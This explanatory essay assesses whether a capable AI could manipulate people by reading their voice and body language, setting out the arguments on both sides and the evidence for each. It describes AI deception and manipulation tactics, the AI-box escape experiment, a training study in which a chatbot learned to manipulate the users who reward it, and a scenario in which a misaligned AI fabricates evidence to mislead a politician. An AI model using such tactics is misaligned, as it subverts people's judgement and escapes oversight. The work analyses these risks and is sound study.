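# Could a capable AI manipulate people by reading their voice and body language, and how is persuasion risk assessed?

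## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Most research on it concerns written conversation with chatbots, which run on large language models (programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce language in reply). AI systems can now also take in a person's voice, face and movements during a conversation. Some writers on AI risk argue that a sufficiently capable system could tell from these signals when someone is lying, what they feel and where they are weak, and could use this to steer them.

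Suppose an IT administrator at a company gets a video call from an AI system that uses a generated face and voice to pose as a colleague on the security team. It asks her to reset the login on a senior engineer's account and says the request is urgent. She pauses, glances away from the camera and says, in a slightly higher voice than before, that she will have to check. The system detects her hesitation and stops pressing her to hurry. It tells her that she is right to be careful and that her manager has already approved the reset, and she resets the login.

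Parts of the invented case already happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists among current crimes the use of a person's cloned voice or likeness to trick system administrators into sharing login credentials. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* reports that in 2024 an employee of the engineering group Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes (synthetic likenesses) of senior colleagues and then made 15 transfers worth £20 million. The research firm Gartner surveyed 297 senior security leaders between March and May 2026, and 36% reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's video call in the past year, according to Help Net Security's *The latest deepfake numbers give CISOs plenty to worry about* (2026). But the Hong Kong fraud, as the press described it, needed only faces that the employee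 trusted. In the invented case, the system also changed its approach in response to how the administrator looked and sounded, and the worry about AI reading people depends on that step.

### Five steps

For the reading to have cost the company its login, five things must have happened in turn:

1. The administrator's behaviour carried information. Her pause, her glance and her rise in pitch differed from what she would have done if she had felt at ease.
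2. The system extracted that information from a compressed picture and a slightly delayed sound.
3. The system inferred a lie, an emotion or a weakness from it, such as a fear of seeming unhelpful.
4. The system picked a better message because of that inference.
5. The administrator then did something harmful that she would not otherwise have done.

A nonverbal cue is a feature of face, gaze, posture, movement or tone of voice that might indicate a mental state. Even a real cue that is easy to record can have several possible causes. The administrator may have paused because she suspected a fraud, because an email distracted her, or because the connection lagged. A camera that times the pause to the millisecond can't show which explanation is right, so better sensors do not by themselves lead to better inferences.

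The claim also requires that the system chose its message because of what it read in her face. Many sales scripts switch to reassurance after any objection, whoever raises it. If the system would have done the same, reading her face contributed nothing, even though the call succeeded. She also said aloud that she would have to check, so her hesitation would have been clear from a transcript alone. Isolating the value of live signals therefore requires comparing a system that receives them with the same system given only the words.

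The whole sequence is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If each has a 50% chance, it succeeds once in 32 attempts. Even a low success rate can still pose a risk, because the system can try more than once. Within a conversation, it can observe how the person responds to its first guess and revise it. A caller who phones a thousand administrators, with a one-in-32 chance of success each time, would still get about 31 logins.

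If any step fails, this route to manipulation fails, but others remain open. Even if faces and voices revealed almost nothing about what people think, an AI system could still impersonate a manager, invent an emergency, offer money, or supply more arguments than the listener can check. It could also use sources other than voice and body language to infer what people want. Cicero, a system that Meta built in 2022 to play the strategy game Diplomacy, negotiated with human players by private text message. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) attributes part of its success to its ability to predict the other players' intentions and fit its messages to them. Cicero did this without seeing or hearing anyone, though only within one game.

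### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. It can be innocent, as when the system sends the administrator a genuine approval, and she verifies it and resets the login.

Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. The system would be manipulating her if it detected that she hates to seem unhelpful and told her that the whole team is stuck because of her. Even if the remark were true, it would be manipulative because the system is using her guilt to stop her from thinking about whether she should reset the login at all.

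Deception is deliberately causing a false belief, as the system does when it presents itself as a colleague. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats deception as a special case of manipulation. So does *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models (Jones and Bergen, 2024).

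Coercion is different in kind because it changes a person's options and leaves their reasoning intact. The system coerces the administrator if it threatens to publish her private messages unless she complies. Her reasoning may be sound when she decides to give in. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the usual scheme in medical ethics, in which coercion is influence by irresistible threats, rational persuasion is influence by reason and argument, and manipulation is everything in between.

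That last category is probably too wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which sways people by something other than reasons but which hardly anyone would call manipulative. Other philosophers narrow the term by requiring that the influence be hidden, and Jones and Bergen follow them. This fits the video call reasonably well, since the administrator does not know that software is analysing her voice, but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target usually notices. The philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, is closest to the worry about reading people. He holds that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness, and a system that could find weaknesses from live signals would have more of them to exploit.

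The word "deliberately" in the definition of deception is hard to apply to language models because researchers disagree about whether the models have intentions. Burtell and Woodside drop the requirement of intent from their definition of AI persuasion. Jones and Bergen draw a finer distinction, using "strategic deception" for cases where a system can give true answers but produces false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. This excludes simple mistakes, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong. The caller in the example deceives strategically if it identifies itself correctly in other settings but gives a false name when someone has told it to obtain a login.

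Reading a person is not manipulative in itself. A doctor who notices that a patient is frightened, and slows down, has gone through the first four steps and has probably helped the patient to reason. Whether the same ability does harm depends on what message follows and what the person then does. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the manipulative attempt itself, which wrongs the administrator even if she refuses, because it tries to subvert her judgement. The lost login is an outcome harm. They measure process harm by how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity), and outcome harm by how far people's beliefs or actions change after contact with the model, compared with a control group (its efficacy).

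### Accuracy, effect size and percentage points

Research on lie detection mostly reports detection accuracy, the share of statements that a judge correctly calls true or false. A judge who hears 50 lies and 50 true statements might correctly identify 20 of the lies and 34 of the true statements, an accuracy of 54%. Guessing at random would give about 50%. This judge has called 64 statements true and only 36 false. Psychologists use the term truth bias for this tendency to believe what people say.

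An accuracy figure means little unless we know what share of the statements were lies. Someone who believes everything scores 50% when half the statements are true and 90% when nine in ten are true, without detecting any lies in either case. When lies are rare, even an accurate system can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a system judges both lies and truths correctly nine times in ten, and that 10 statements in 1,000 are lies. It catches 9 of the lies but also flags 99 of the 990 true statements, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are correct. A caller that changed its approach at every alarm would mostly be reacting to true statements.

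Effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's average. In an invented example, people who are lying speak at an average pitch of 205 hertz, people who are telling the truth average 200, and the standard deviation in each group is 25, so *d* is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. The two groups overlap almost entirely. If pitch follows a bell curve in both, and lies and truths are equally common, the best rule is to call everyone above 202.5 hertz a liar, and that rule is right about 54% of the time. With a *d* of 1, the best rule would be right about 69% of the time. A difference between averages can therefore be real and still be of little use for judging an individual.

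Persuasion researchers more often report a change in percentage points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging written messages with a human or AI persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. If both groups started at a similar level, and average agreement ended at 51 in the control group and 61 among those who met a persuader, the effect would be 10 percentage points. The experiments found effects of 4.7 points for ordinary people acting as persuaders, 8.3 for elite debaters and about 13.9 for AI.

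An average shift of 14 points could come from everyone moving by 14, or from one person in five moving by 70 while the others stayed put, so it doesn't mean that 14% of people changed sides. The meaning of a point also depends on the scale. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to charity, one percentage point meant one extra penny donated per person on average. Percentage points also differ from percentages. If the share of administrators who reset a login on request rises from 10% to 15%, it has risen by five percentage points, which is a 50% increase.

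### What systems do, what they could do, and what tests can show

Arguments about manipulation by AI often mix claims about what today's systems do, what a much more capable system could do, and what a test can show about either. Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds many laboratory studies in which conversation with an AI changed people's beliefs, and only limited evidence of how well current systems persuade people in real-world settings. The deepfake incidents in Gartner's survey show that criminals impersonate colleagues on live calls, but they do not show that any software on those calls read the employee's voice or body language. In ITPro's article, an industry specialist in scam prevention describes synthetic identities that can "respond dynamically during a live conversation", but answering questions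 live is much easier than working out what the questioner fears.

The claim about a much more capable system is that all five steps would succeed if its abilities grew far enough. A current model's poor performance neither refutes nor supports this, and anyone who makes the claim should explain which steps improve with ability and which do not. Skill at choosing words might keep growing for a long time, but the information in a person's pause is fixed, however capable the listener.

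Ethics is one limit on these tests. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers cannot defensibly cause participants real harm, so they used small stakes, such as whether a person would give up part of a $3 bonus. Someone who gives up a dollar in a study may still refuse to hand over a login at work. Simulated participants avoid the ethical problem, but the results are then only as good as the simulation. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the model used manipulative tactics more often in artificially generated dialogues than with real people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. Tests in which people only type also leave out live signals. They can show how persuasive a model is in writing, which is important, but not whether a camera would make it more persuasive.

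Some people claim that a sufficiently capable AI would read people's voices, faces and behaviour well enough to find their weak points and steer them into acts they would otherwise refuse. Sceptics think that even a very capable system would not gain much this way, because behaviour reveals too little or people are too hard to persuade. Others think that an AI does not need to read people, since with words alone it can already persuade and deceive well enough to be dangerous.

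## The case that a capable AI would read people and steer them

Most writers who expect AI systems to manipulate people base their argument on social skill in general, and few mention faces or voices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. He describes several "superpowers", abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which would help the AI escape human control, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter.

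An AI that lacked social skill could build it if it excelled at AI research. Bostrom argues that once a system can learn well enough to raise its own intelligence, all other intellectual abilities are "within a system's indirect reach". A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* adds that an AI with exceptional social skill could also get human researchers to help improve it. Persuasion would probably matter most at the beginning. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in a 2025 book that a new superintelligence would at first need people to let it operate.

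*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, argues that a superintelligence might "understand the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiates with", contrary to the common picture of AI as brilliant at technology and clueless about people. Persuasion is a different skill from proving theorems, but a much more intelligent system might still learn it better than any human has. Some people who lack normal emotions are very good at winning friends and followers, so a machine would not have to feel fear to exploit it.

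None of this shows how much social skill can achieve. A perfect poker player would beat every human over a long evening and still lose many hands, because the other players' cards stay hidden. Bostrom also warns against imagining a superintelligence as a kind of person, which is a reason not to expect a machine either to be socially awkward or to influence people as a charming human would, by watching their faces.

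### Yudkowsky's security argument

Yudkowsky makes a more ambitious argument in a 2026 dialogue set on a quiz show called "Can a superintelligence do THAT?". A sceptic and a veteran guess what is possible, and the sceptic keeps ruling out things that human researchers have already done.

A superintelligence might be able to film a device's power light and work out the secret key that the device uses to sign messages. A processor's power draw varies slightly with the calculation it is doing, which depends on the key, so a light on the same circuit flickers very faintly in a pattern that also depends on the key. The flicker is too fast to capture at 60 frames a second, but a phone camera records each frame line by line, so it can measure the light far more often than that. Security researchers used an iPhone 13 to recover a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8 by filming the power light on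 a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with the Samsung. This is a side-channel attack, which gets a secret from a physical by-product of a computation rather than by breaking the mathematics of the code.

A program can change a part of memory even when a valid mathematical proof shows that it will never write there. In an attack called Rowhammer, the program rapidly accesses neighbouring memory cells in a pattern that electrically disturbs the forbidden cells and changes what they hold.

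The last question is what a superintelligence could do to a person just by talking. The sceptic answers that humans are ornery and can always refuse. Yudkowsky's reply, put into steps, is this:

1. A brain is a physical system made of parts, and what a person hears changes what those parts do.
2. A security expert who attacks a system looks for any chain of causes that ends in the desired state. A good argument is only one such chain.
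3. A secure system is one that no input can push into a forbidden state. Human minds fall far short of this, since people accept invalid arguments and pass bad ideas on to one another.
4. A superintelligence could understand a person's thinking in more detail than the person does, and could search many more chains.
5. The person's determination to refuse is part of the same system, so the AI can plan around it. Someone who is certain that nothing could sway him may decide that it is safe to keep listening.
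6. It would be very surprising if such a search found nothing useful.

The third step is hard to dispute. But a person's mind can be insecure even if a stranger can't get that person to do a specific thing in a specific conversation. Someone has surely talked the administrator in the invented video call into some false beliefs, but that does not mean a caller can talk her into resetting a login this afternoon.

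The fourth step involves reading people. However well a system understands brains in general, it still has to learn about this administrator from what she writes, says or shows. Yudkowsky's sceptic says there may be some secret series of words that would move a given person, but perhaps even a superintelligence could not work it out from a social media profile. The old hand answers that people are too quick to call a thing impossible when they cannot see how to do it. That is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it does not show that the necessary information is available.

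Yudkowsky accepts that some things are beyond any intelligence. An experienced character in his writing rules out travelling much faster than light, because physics forbids it and we see no sign in the sky that anyone has done it. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a conversation can do to a person, so the argument doesn't settle how far persuasion can go.

### Does behaviour leak like a power light?

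The power light attack supports the idea that an AI could read people, and Rowhammer supports the idea that it could steer them. The power light attack shows that a signal nobody notices can carry a secret. It also suggests that nonverbal cues could matter even if each one is weak, because a side-channel attack works by combining a great many measurements that are almost useless on their own.

The same could work for people in principle. Suppose a system measures 25 cues in a speaker's voice and face, each as weak as the pitch difference in the earlier example (an effect size of 0.2, or about 54% accuracy). If the cues vary independently, their combined effect size is 0.2 × √25 = 1, which gives about 69% accuracy. A hundred independent cues would give about 84%.

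But cues from one body seldom vary independently. If the administrator is tired, her pitch, gaze and pauses may all change together. If *n* cues each have an effect size of *d*, and any two of them have a correlation of *r* among people in the same state, their combined effect size is *d* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)). If *r* is 0.2, the 25 cues give an accuracy of about 58%, and adding more cues of the same kind would never raise it above 59%. So the more weak cues share the same causes, the less a capable system could gain by combining them.

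Engineers also know why the power use of a phone's processor depends on the key, but nobody has a similar account of how a hidden fear would show in a face. The phone had to use the same key continuously for about an hour while the camera ran, whereas a person's thoughts change from one second to the next, partly because of what the caller says. An attacker can immediately check whether a recovered key is correct. If a caller concludes that the administrator hates to seem unhelpful, her giving in wouldn't confirm it, because she might have done so for another reason.

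The quiz show also includes only successes. For every leak that security researchers turned into an attack, there may be many faint signals that contained no information. The analogy gives a reason to look for a readable leak in human behaviour, but someone would still have to demonstrate one, as researchers did with the power-light attack.

### Sensing a reaction and trying again

Louis Rosenberg, founder of the company Unanimous AI, makes a different argument, that a system could manipulate people without understanding them very well. He set it out in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023) and develops it in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026). A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature by measuring the temperature, switching the heater on or off, and measuring again. Rosenberg expects AI systems to use the same kind of feedback on people by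 trying to influence someone, detecting the reaction, adjusting their tactics and repeating.

His example is a man in a coffeehouse who wears glasses that can add realistic images and sounds to what he sees and hears. While he looks away, the system places a lifelike couple at the next table. They chat until his gaze or a slight smile shows that he is listening. Then they turn to the car they have just bought, because a sponsor has paid to reach this man, who is looking to buy one. He never speaks to them, but he seems more attentive when they mention the engine, so they talk about performance. When his attention fades at the sound system, they drop the subject.

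With this loop, the system can work with less accurate inferences. It does not have to know why the man likes engines, only that he responded. But a face does not measure how persuaded someone is in the way a thermometer measures the temperature that a thermostat controls. Rosenberg suggests that the man's pupils might contract at a provocative remark, but pupils also contract when the light gets brighter.

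Enough repeated readings can make up for a poor sensor. Suppose a system compares two tactics, and each reading of the person's reaction has a 70% chance of indicating the better one. If the errors are independent, the majority of 15 readings will be right about 95% of the time. If each reading is right only 54% of the time, the system needs about 420 readings to be as accurate. A phone call is too short for that many, but an assistant that someone talks to every day could collect them within months.

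Rosenberg expects platforms to keep such records. He says a platform could learn over time which tactics work on a person, while the person thinks each new character is a stranger. This is probably the strongest part of his case for live signals. Much of the overlap between liars and truth-tellers comes from differences between people, and a system that has heard the administrator for a year can compare the pitch of her voice today with its usual pitch. Rosenberg also describes an "emotional asymmetry" in which the system can read the person's face, but the person learns nothing from the system's face because software generated it for effect.

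Rosenberg wrote in VentureBeat in 2023 that AI systems would soon read emotions in "your vocal inflections, facial expressions and even your posture", and he applied this to a future superintelligence as well as to advertising. His 2026 chapter adds eye movements, pupil size, breathing rate and blood pressure. He says in the chapter that an OpenAI model can already assess a person's emotional state from facial expression, but he gives no figure for how often it is right. Most of the chapter is about what systems "could" do or are "likely" to do.

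Bostrom's superpower is a general ability that does not depend on a camera or microphone. *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions hopes and fears without explaining how the system would learn of them. The camera in Yudkowsky's dialogue is pointed at a power light, not at a person. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, cited only written sources in 2023 when he said that AI systems "will be able to manipulate people" because they will have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, as Hogg (2023) reports in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*.

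The feedback loop can also run on text. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "feedback-loop tightening" for a closer connection between observing a user, adapting and influencing the user again. A system that generates text can choose among existing items and also rewrite its argument to suit the user's last reply. Both social media and chatbots can combine these methods, so the paper focuses on how much of the next exchange a system can shape around that reply. The signals are the user's requests, corrections, disclosures and return visits. The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis about design and does not measure any effect.

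Some experimental evidence suggests that a loop of this kind can produce manipulation during training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments that used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train a chatbot on high ratings from simulated users. The results suggest that even if only a tiny fraction of users reward manipulative replies, the model may learn to manipulate those users in particular, without being told to look for them. However, other language models played the users, and the chatbot worked only from text.

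### The AI-box experiment

The best-known attempt to test whether talking is enough is older than chatbots of this kind. Around 2002, people often suggested that a dangerous AI could be kept on a sealed computer with a single channel to its programmers, who would refuse to release it. *AI safety mindset* compares this kind of confidence to that of a programmer who invents a weak cipher and imagines an attacker staring at the scrambled text and giving up. Yudkowsky asked what he would do if he were the AI on the sealed computer and did not give up.

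He offered to play the AI against people who said that nothing could persuade them. Each opponent would play a gatekeeper with the power to release it. They would type in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and he would pay if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and he reports that both let him out. Two hours was the minimum, although the Spectator's retelling gives the AI "only two hours".

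The two games began with no agreed rules beyond secrecy and that minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol afterwards, and says that he had kept to the AI's side of it in both games:

- The person playing the AI may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words does not count.
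- The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by flatly refusing or dropping out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, and may not bring in friends or a committee.
- The AI player supplies the results of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can produce one, and it works.
- Neither player ever reveals what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree.

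After these games, people offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. He thought they were curious and did not sincerely believe they were immune to persuasion, but he played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. A player known as Tuxedage later lost two games for higher stakes. One lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, with $750 due if the AI won. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had reported three wins and three losses. Other players have also persuaded the Gatekeeper to release them, as in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

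Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together report winning six of the eleven games in which they played the AI. That record is weak evidence of how often an AI would succeed, because the gatekeepers volunteered and knew they were facing a human in a game. The gatekeeper who lost to Yudkowsky for high stakes wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and had wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. A real gatekeeper could also test a cancer cure that the AI offered, or go home and think about it. But a real AI might have a real cure to offer, and it would be more capable than the humans who played its part.

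The secrecy makes the games even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that nobody could read one and say, "I wouldn't have been convinced by that." His worry is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument, to emotional pressure or to curiosity. Yudkowsky has said only that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

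Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he meant the games to refute one claim, that a person who has firmly decided to refuse cannot be persuaded. A single counterexample is enough to do that. If the reports are accurate, Russell and McFadzean were wrong to think they could not be persuaded, and others who feel equally sure should be less confident. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they cannot establish his much stronger claim that a superhuman AI could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

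The games also don't support the idea that an AI would need to see or hear anyone. The person playing the AI had only the gatekeeper's typed words and the delays between them. One gatekeeper wrote that Tuxedage, who played the AI, had exploited a vulnerability that the gatekeeper already knew about but had never expected to matter in the game.

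## Why others doubt it, or think reading people is unnecessary

Under the rules of the AI-box experiment, the gatekeeper had to keep talking until the time was up. Outside a game, people can hang up, ask a colleague or lose interest. Some writers think people are too hard to read, and too hard to persuade, for an AI to steer them as Yudkowsky and Rosenberg fear. Others agree that AI systems could gain dangerous influence over people, but think this influence would depend little on reading faces and voices.

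If people are hard to persuade, there is less to worry about. But if an AI can manipulate them without reading their voice and body language, taking away its camera and microphone would leave most of the danger in place.

### Are people gullible?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans evolved to check what others tell them. In a 2024 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that he builds on an idea from the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague that communication survives only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening usually harmed the listener, evolution would favour those who stopped listening, just as animals that live in caves may lose their sight.

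Even enemies can both gain from a signal if it is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the jump gives the dogs good evidence that the animal would outrun them. A foetus has no such way to prove how much food it needs. It and its mother compete over resources by both producing large amounts of hormones, and the mother gives about as much as she would have given anyway.

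Humans accept far more of what others communicate than chimpanzees, which mostly ignore a person who points to where something is. Mercier thinks humans can do this safely because they became good at checking what they are told, a combination he calls "open vigilance". He doesn't think they started out gullible and slowly learned to doubt. *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) reviews evidence that people compare a message with what they already believe, and trust a source according to how competent and well-meaning it seems. They also change their minds quite easily when someone demonstrates the right answer to a logic puzzle, even if they were sure of a wrong one.

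The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether this vigilance might fail in modern conditions, as our taste for rich food does when snacks are cheap. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. That is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because people become overweight by eating slightly too much every day. If an AI assistant pushed its user slightly in one direction every day, the effects could add up in a similar way.

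Mercier says he knows little about language models, but he does not think we should worry about them misleading the public. His main reason is that attention is scarce. Another thousand articles make no difference if nobody reads them, and a book more persuasive than any human could write would still reach few people, most of whom already held strong views. If AI does add something, he expects it to come from personalising messages. For example, the philosopher Peter Singer would probably persuade more readers if he could answer each one's objections. But people have little time for such conversations, and someone persuaded by an argument made only for them can't easily pass it on.

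Mercier's point about attention is now the weakest part of his case. He says people change their minds through repeated discussions with someone they have no reason to distrust, and he finds it hard to imagine how anyone could scale up these discussions. A chatbot that people consult every day about their work and troubles comes close to doing that. Attention is also no obstacle in the hypothetical video call, because the administrator has already answered.

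He also theorizes that vigilance works only while honest signals are hard to fake. The administrator checks that the caller looks and sounds like a colleague, which worked when only the colleague could produce that face and voice. An impostor can now generate both, so the check is no longer reliable. People should eventually learn to ignore such signals, but the administrator may not have learned to by the time of the call.

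Mercier accepts that people can be fooled. He says in Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* that he doesn't claim they are "completely impervious", and his book opens with a con artist who got 20 euros out of him. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with him that writers have exaggerated how gullible people are, but finds his claim that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful far less convincing. A caller who can try a thousand administrators can succeed even if the average one isn't gullible.

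### A limit that intelligence cannot lift

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson make a different argument in *The Power of Intelligence*, which introduces an investigation by the research group AI Impacts. Their argument is about how well anyone could predict a person. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out nearly right soon becomes useless. Weather simulations, for example, do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the local climate.

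Better measurement extends a forecast surprisingly little. A forecast stays useful for *t* × log₂(*E*/*e*) hours, where *e* is the initial error, *E* is the largest tolerable error, and *t* is the number of hours the error takes to double. Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore adds only about 10*t* hours. Quantum physics also sets a minimum for *e*, so even a system with unlimited intelligence could not extend the forecast indefinitely.

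Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson say nobody knows which is true of the whole brain. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over someone.

Unlike the vigilance Mercier describes, this limit would not weaken as AI improved. But it applies to forecasts made in advance, and a manipulator can usually keep observing the target. One commenter on *The Power of Intelligence* notes that people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can still control it. Similarly, the caller does not have to predict the administrator's third sentence, because it can listen and then respond. Rosenberg's feedback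 loop depends on this ability to react to each response as it comes.

Another commenter answers that the manipulator then has to stay in contact. Once contact stops, the person drifts away from where the system was steering them, and a nature retreat might be enough to clear their head. So chaos is an obstacle to a plan that has to run for months without supervision, but it offers little protection from an assistant that someone talks to every day, or from a caller who needs one action in the next ten minutes. It also does not prevent a system from predicting averages, so a fraudster may know roughly how many administrators will comply without knowing which ones.

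### Societies and campaigns

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay arguing that AI persuasion is dangerous, begins with a friend's objection. The friend argues that hackers can take over a computer suddenly, but societies notice strange events, adapt and push back. The friend also says there is "mostly an efficient market for power", meaning that rivals already compete for any influence that is easy to get, so a newcomer shouldn't expect to find much left.

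There is some reason to expect people to adapt. In *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (2025), Wiblin predicts that people will stop trusting videos from unknown sources, as they learned long ago not to trust something merely because it was in writing. Companies can also make rules that don't depend on anyone's judgement. If an administrator must always call back on a known number before resetting a login, the caller's skill at reading her hesitation matters much less.

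But a society learns from the tricks it notices. Other companies could learn from the fraud against Arup because Arup discovered it. If a system manipulates someone in a private conversation and they never realise it, nobody else learns anything. A system that takes a different approach with each person also leaves no single trick to warn people about.

Political campaigns provide some of the best evidence that people are hard to move, because campaigners have money, experience and a strong wish to win. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments on American campaign methods such as letters, phone calls and home visits, and ran nine new experiments with a national canvassing organisation. Their best estimate of the effect of such contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election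 was zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, though they had less evidence for it.

Opposing campaigns did not simply cancel each other out, because the experiments compared voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had not, and a rival could not have known which were which. Kalla and Broockman think most voters follow their party and, by election day, have already heard whatever a campaigner might tell them. Contact many months earlier often changed people's answers in surveys soon afterwards, but the effect faded before the vote. Campaigns also had meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow.

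These findings are good evidence against an AI that could swing a presidential election by sending everyone a message. They are much weaker evidence against a long effort aimed at one person, because a canvasser is a stranger who visits for a few minutes, while an AI assistant could have a year of conversations to draw on. They also apply less to the caller who wants an administrator to reset a password, since the administrator has no party loyalty on the matter and the caller's influence has to last for only a minute. The fading of persuasive effects does matter for experiments on AI persuasion, many of which measure opinions straight after a conversation.

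An average effect of zero can also include some people who are easy to persuade. The canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which groups of voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition would have. That is a lot in a close election, but it is far from being able to control how people vote.

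These voters were hard to identify in advance. The campaigners found them by trying to persuade people and measuring the results. This fits Rosenberg's account of repeated attempts better than the idea that a system could spot someone's weakness at first sight.

### The trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, argues that people wrongly imagine persuasion as a salesman's pitch. It describes a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as an adviser that is nearly always right, so its users have excellent reasons to trust it. The essay assumes that this AI beats humans at every job they can do remotely, aims to make people believe certain false things, and cooperates with other AIs, and that nobody has taken precautions.

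In the essay's example, an AI wants a politician to believe that his longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician has learned to listen to the AI, because he once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the AI tells him about the adviser in its usual helpful tone. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think-tank report shows that the adviser's foreign policy ideas have been consistently misguided, and angry emails arrive from voters. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments it can find.

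The AI fabricated the report, wrote some of the emails and made sure the politician saw the rest. He thinks several sources agree, but they all lead back to the AI. Suppose he starts with even odds that the adviser is disloyal, and each report against the adviser is twice as likely if the adviser is disloyal. Six independent reports would justify odds of 2⁶, or 64 to 1. If all six come from the same AI, they should count as one report, which justifies odds of only 2 to 1.

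The AI may not need to lie much, because it can deceive people by highlighting some true facts and leaving out others. The essay claims that an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dismissing a loyal colleague, and that this may be all the AI needs. It does not claim that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

The AI in this story doesn't need a camera, because months of the politician's questions and decisions have shown it what kind of evidence he finds convincing. He doesn't have to be gullible either. Mercier says people trust sources that have proved competent, and this AI has. Checking everything would be slow, and according to the essay, people who distrust their AI would probably lose out to rivals who don't.

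The essay's evidence that governments will come to rely on AI includes the Pentagon's January 2026 announcement that the chatbot Grok would operate on its network. A commenter adds that British police defended a ban on Israeli football fans by citing an earlier visit that an AI had made up. The police case shows that an AI's false claims can reach an important decision unchecked. But the chatbot made a mistake, and other people caught it, which gives some support to those who expect the truth to come out.

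Another commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* compares the AI to human technical advisers. Such advisers often have their own agendas, such as exaggerating the threats in their field, and democracies have survived them. Someone replied that a human adviser could rarely influence many other decision-makers as well, and that politicians used to do most of the thinking about whether to believe what they heard. The commenter accepts that the temptation to defer to a much more capable AI would be strong, but objects to calling this persuasion, because the argument hardly depends on how persuasive the AI is.

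It would be a mistake to treat that as a quibble about words.

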